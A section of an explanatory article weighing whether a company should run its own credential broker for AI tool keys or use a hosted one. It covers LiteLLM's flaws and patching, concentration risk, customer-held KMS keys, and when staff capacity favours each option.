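### Running a broker or buying one

A company that runs its own broker decides where the keys are and who can reach them, but it also has to install every security fix itself. The first attacks on the LiteLLM database flaw came about a day and a half after the flaw became widely known, so a team that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks. A hosting provider can update its own machines before it discloses a flaw. LiteLLM reports that it did this across its hosted service for a different login flaw, and that the March packages didn't affect that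 service, though these are the company's own statements about a product it sells.

LiteLLM now plans to give organizations fixes for its worst flaws privately before releasing those fixes to the public, because AI agents can quickly use a public fix to work out an attack. This would reduce the hosted service's advantage for those organizations, but anyone relying on the public version would still get the fix at the same time as attackers.

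The argument against a hosted broker is that it puts even more keys in one place. If 1,000 companies each store 500 keys with one provider, an intruder there could reach 500,000. The broker is better protected than one a customer would run, but it is also a more attractive target. Hartman points out that customers have to trust the provider to secure the broker and keep customers separate, that every credential request takes longer, and that some laws may not allow keys to leave the country. Customers also usually can't inspect the provider's build process, and both LiteLLM attacks came through a build process.

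If the master key is in the customer's own KMS, the customer can see every decryption and stop them all by withdrawing the provider's permission, without waiting for the provider to admit a problem. But an intruder in the provider's running broker can still use the keys until the customer acts, and keep any they have already copied.

The choice depends most on whether the company has people who can install an urgent fix within a day and will notice an alarm at night. A company without them is probably safer using a hosted broker for keys with narrow permissions, such as the issue-sorter's. It could keep keys that can delete data or publish software outside that broker and have a person use them when a task needs it.
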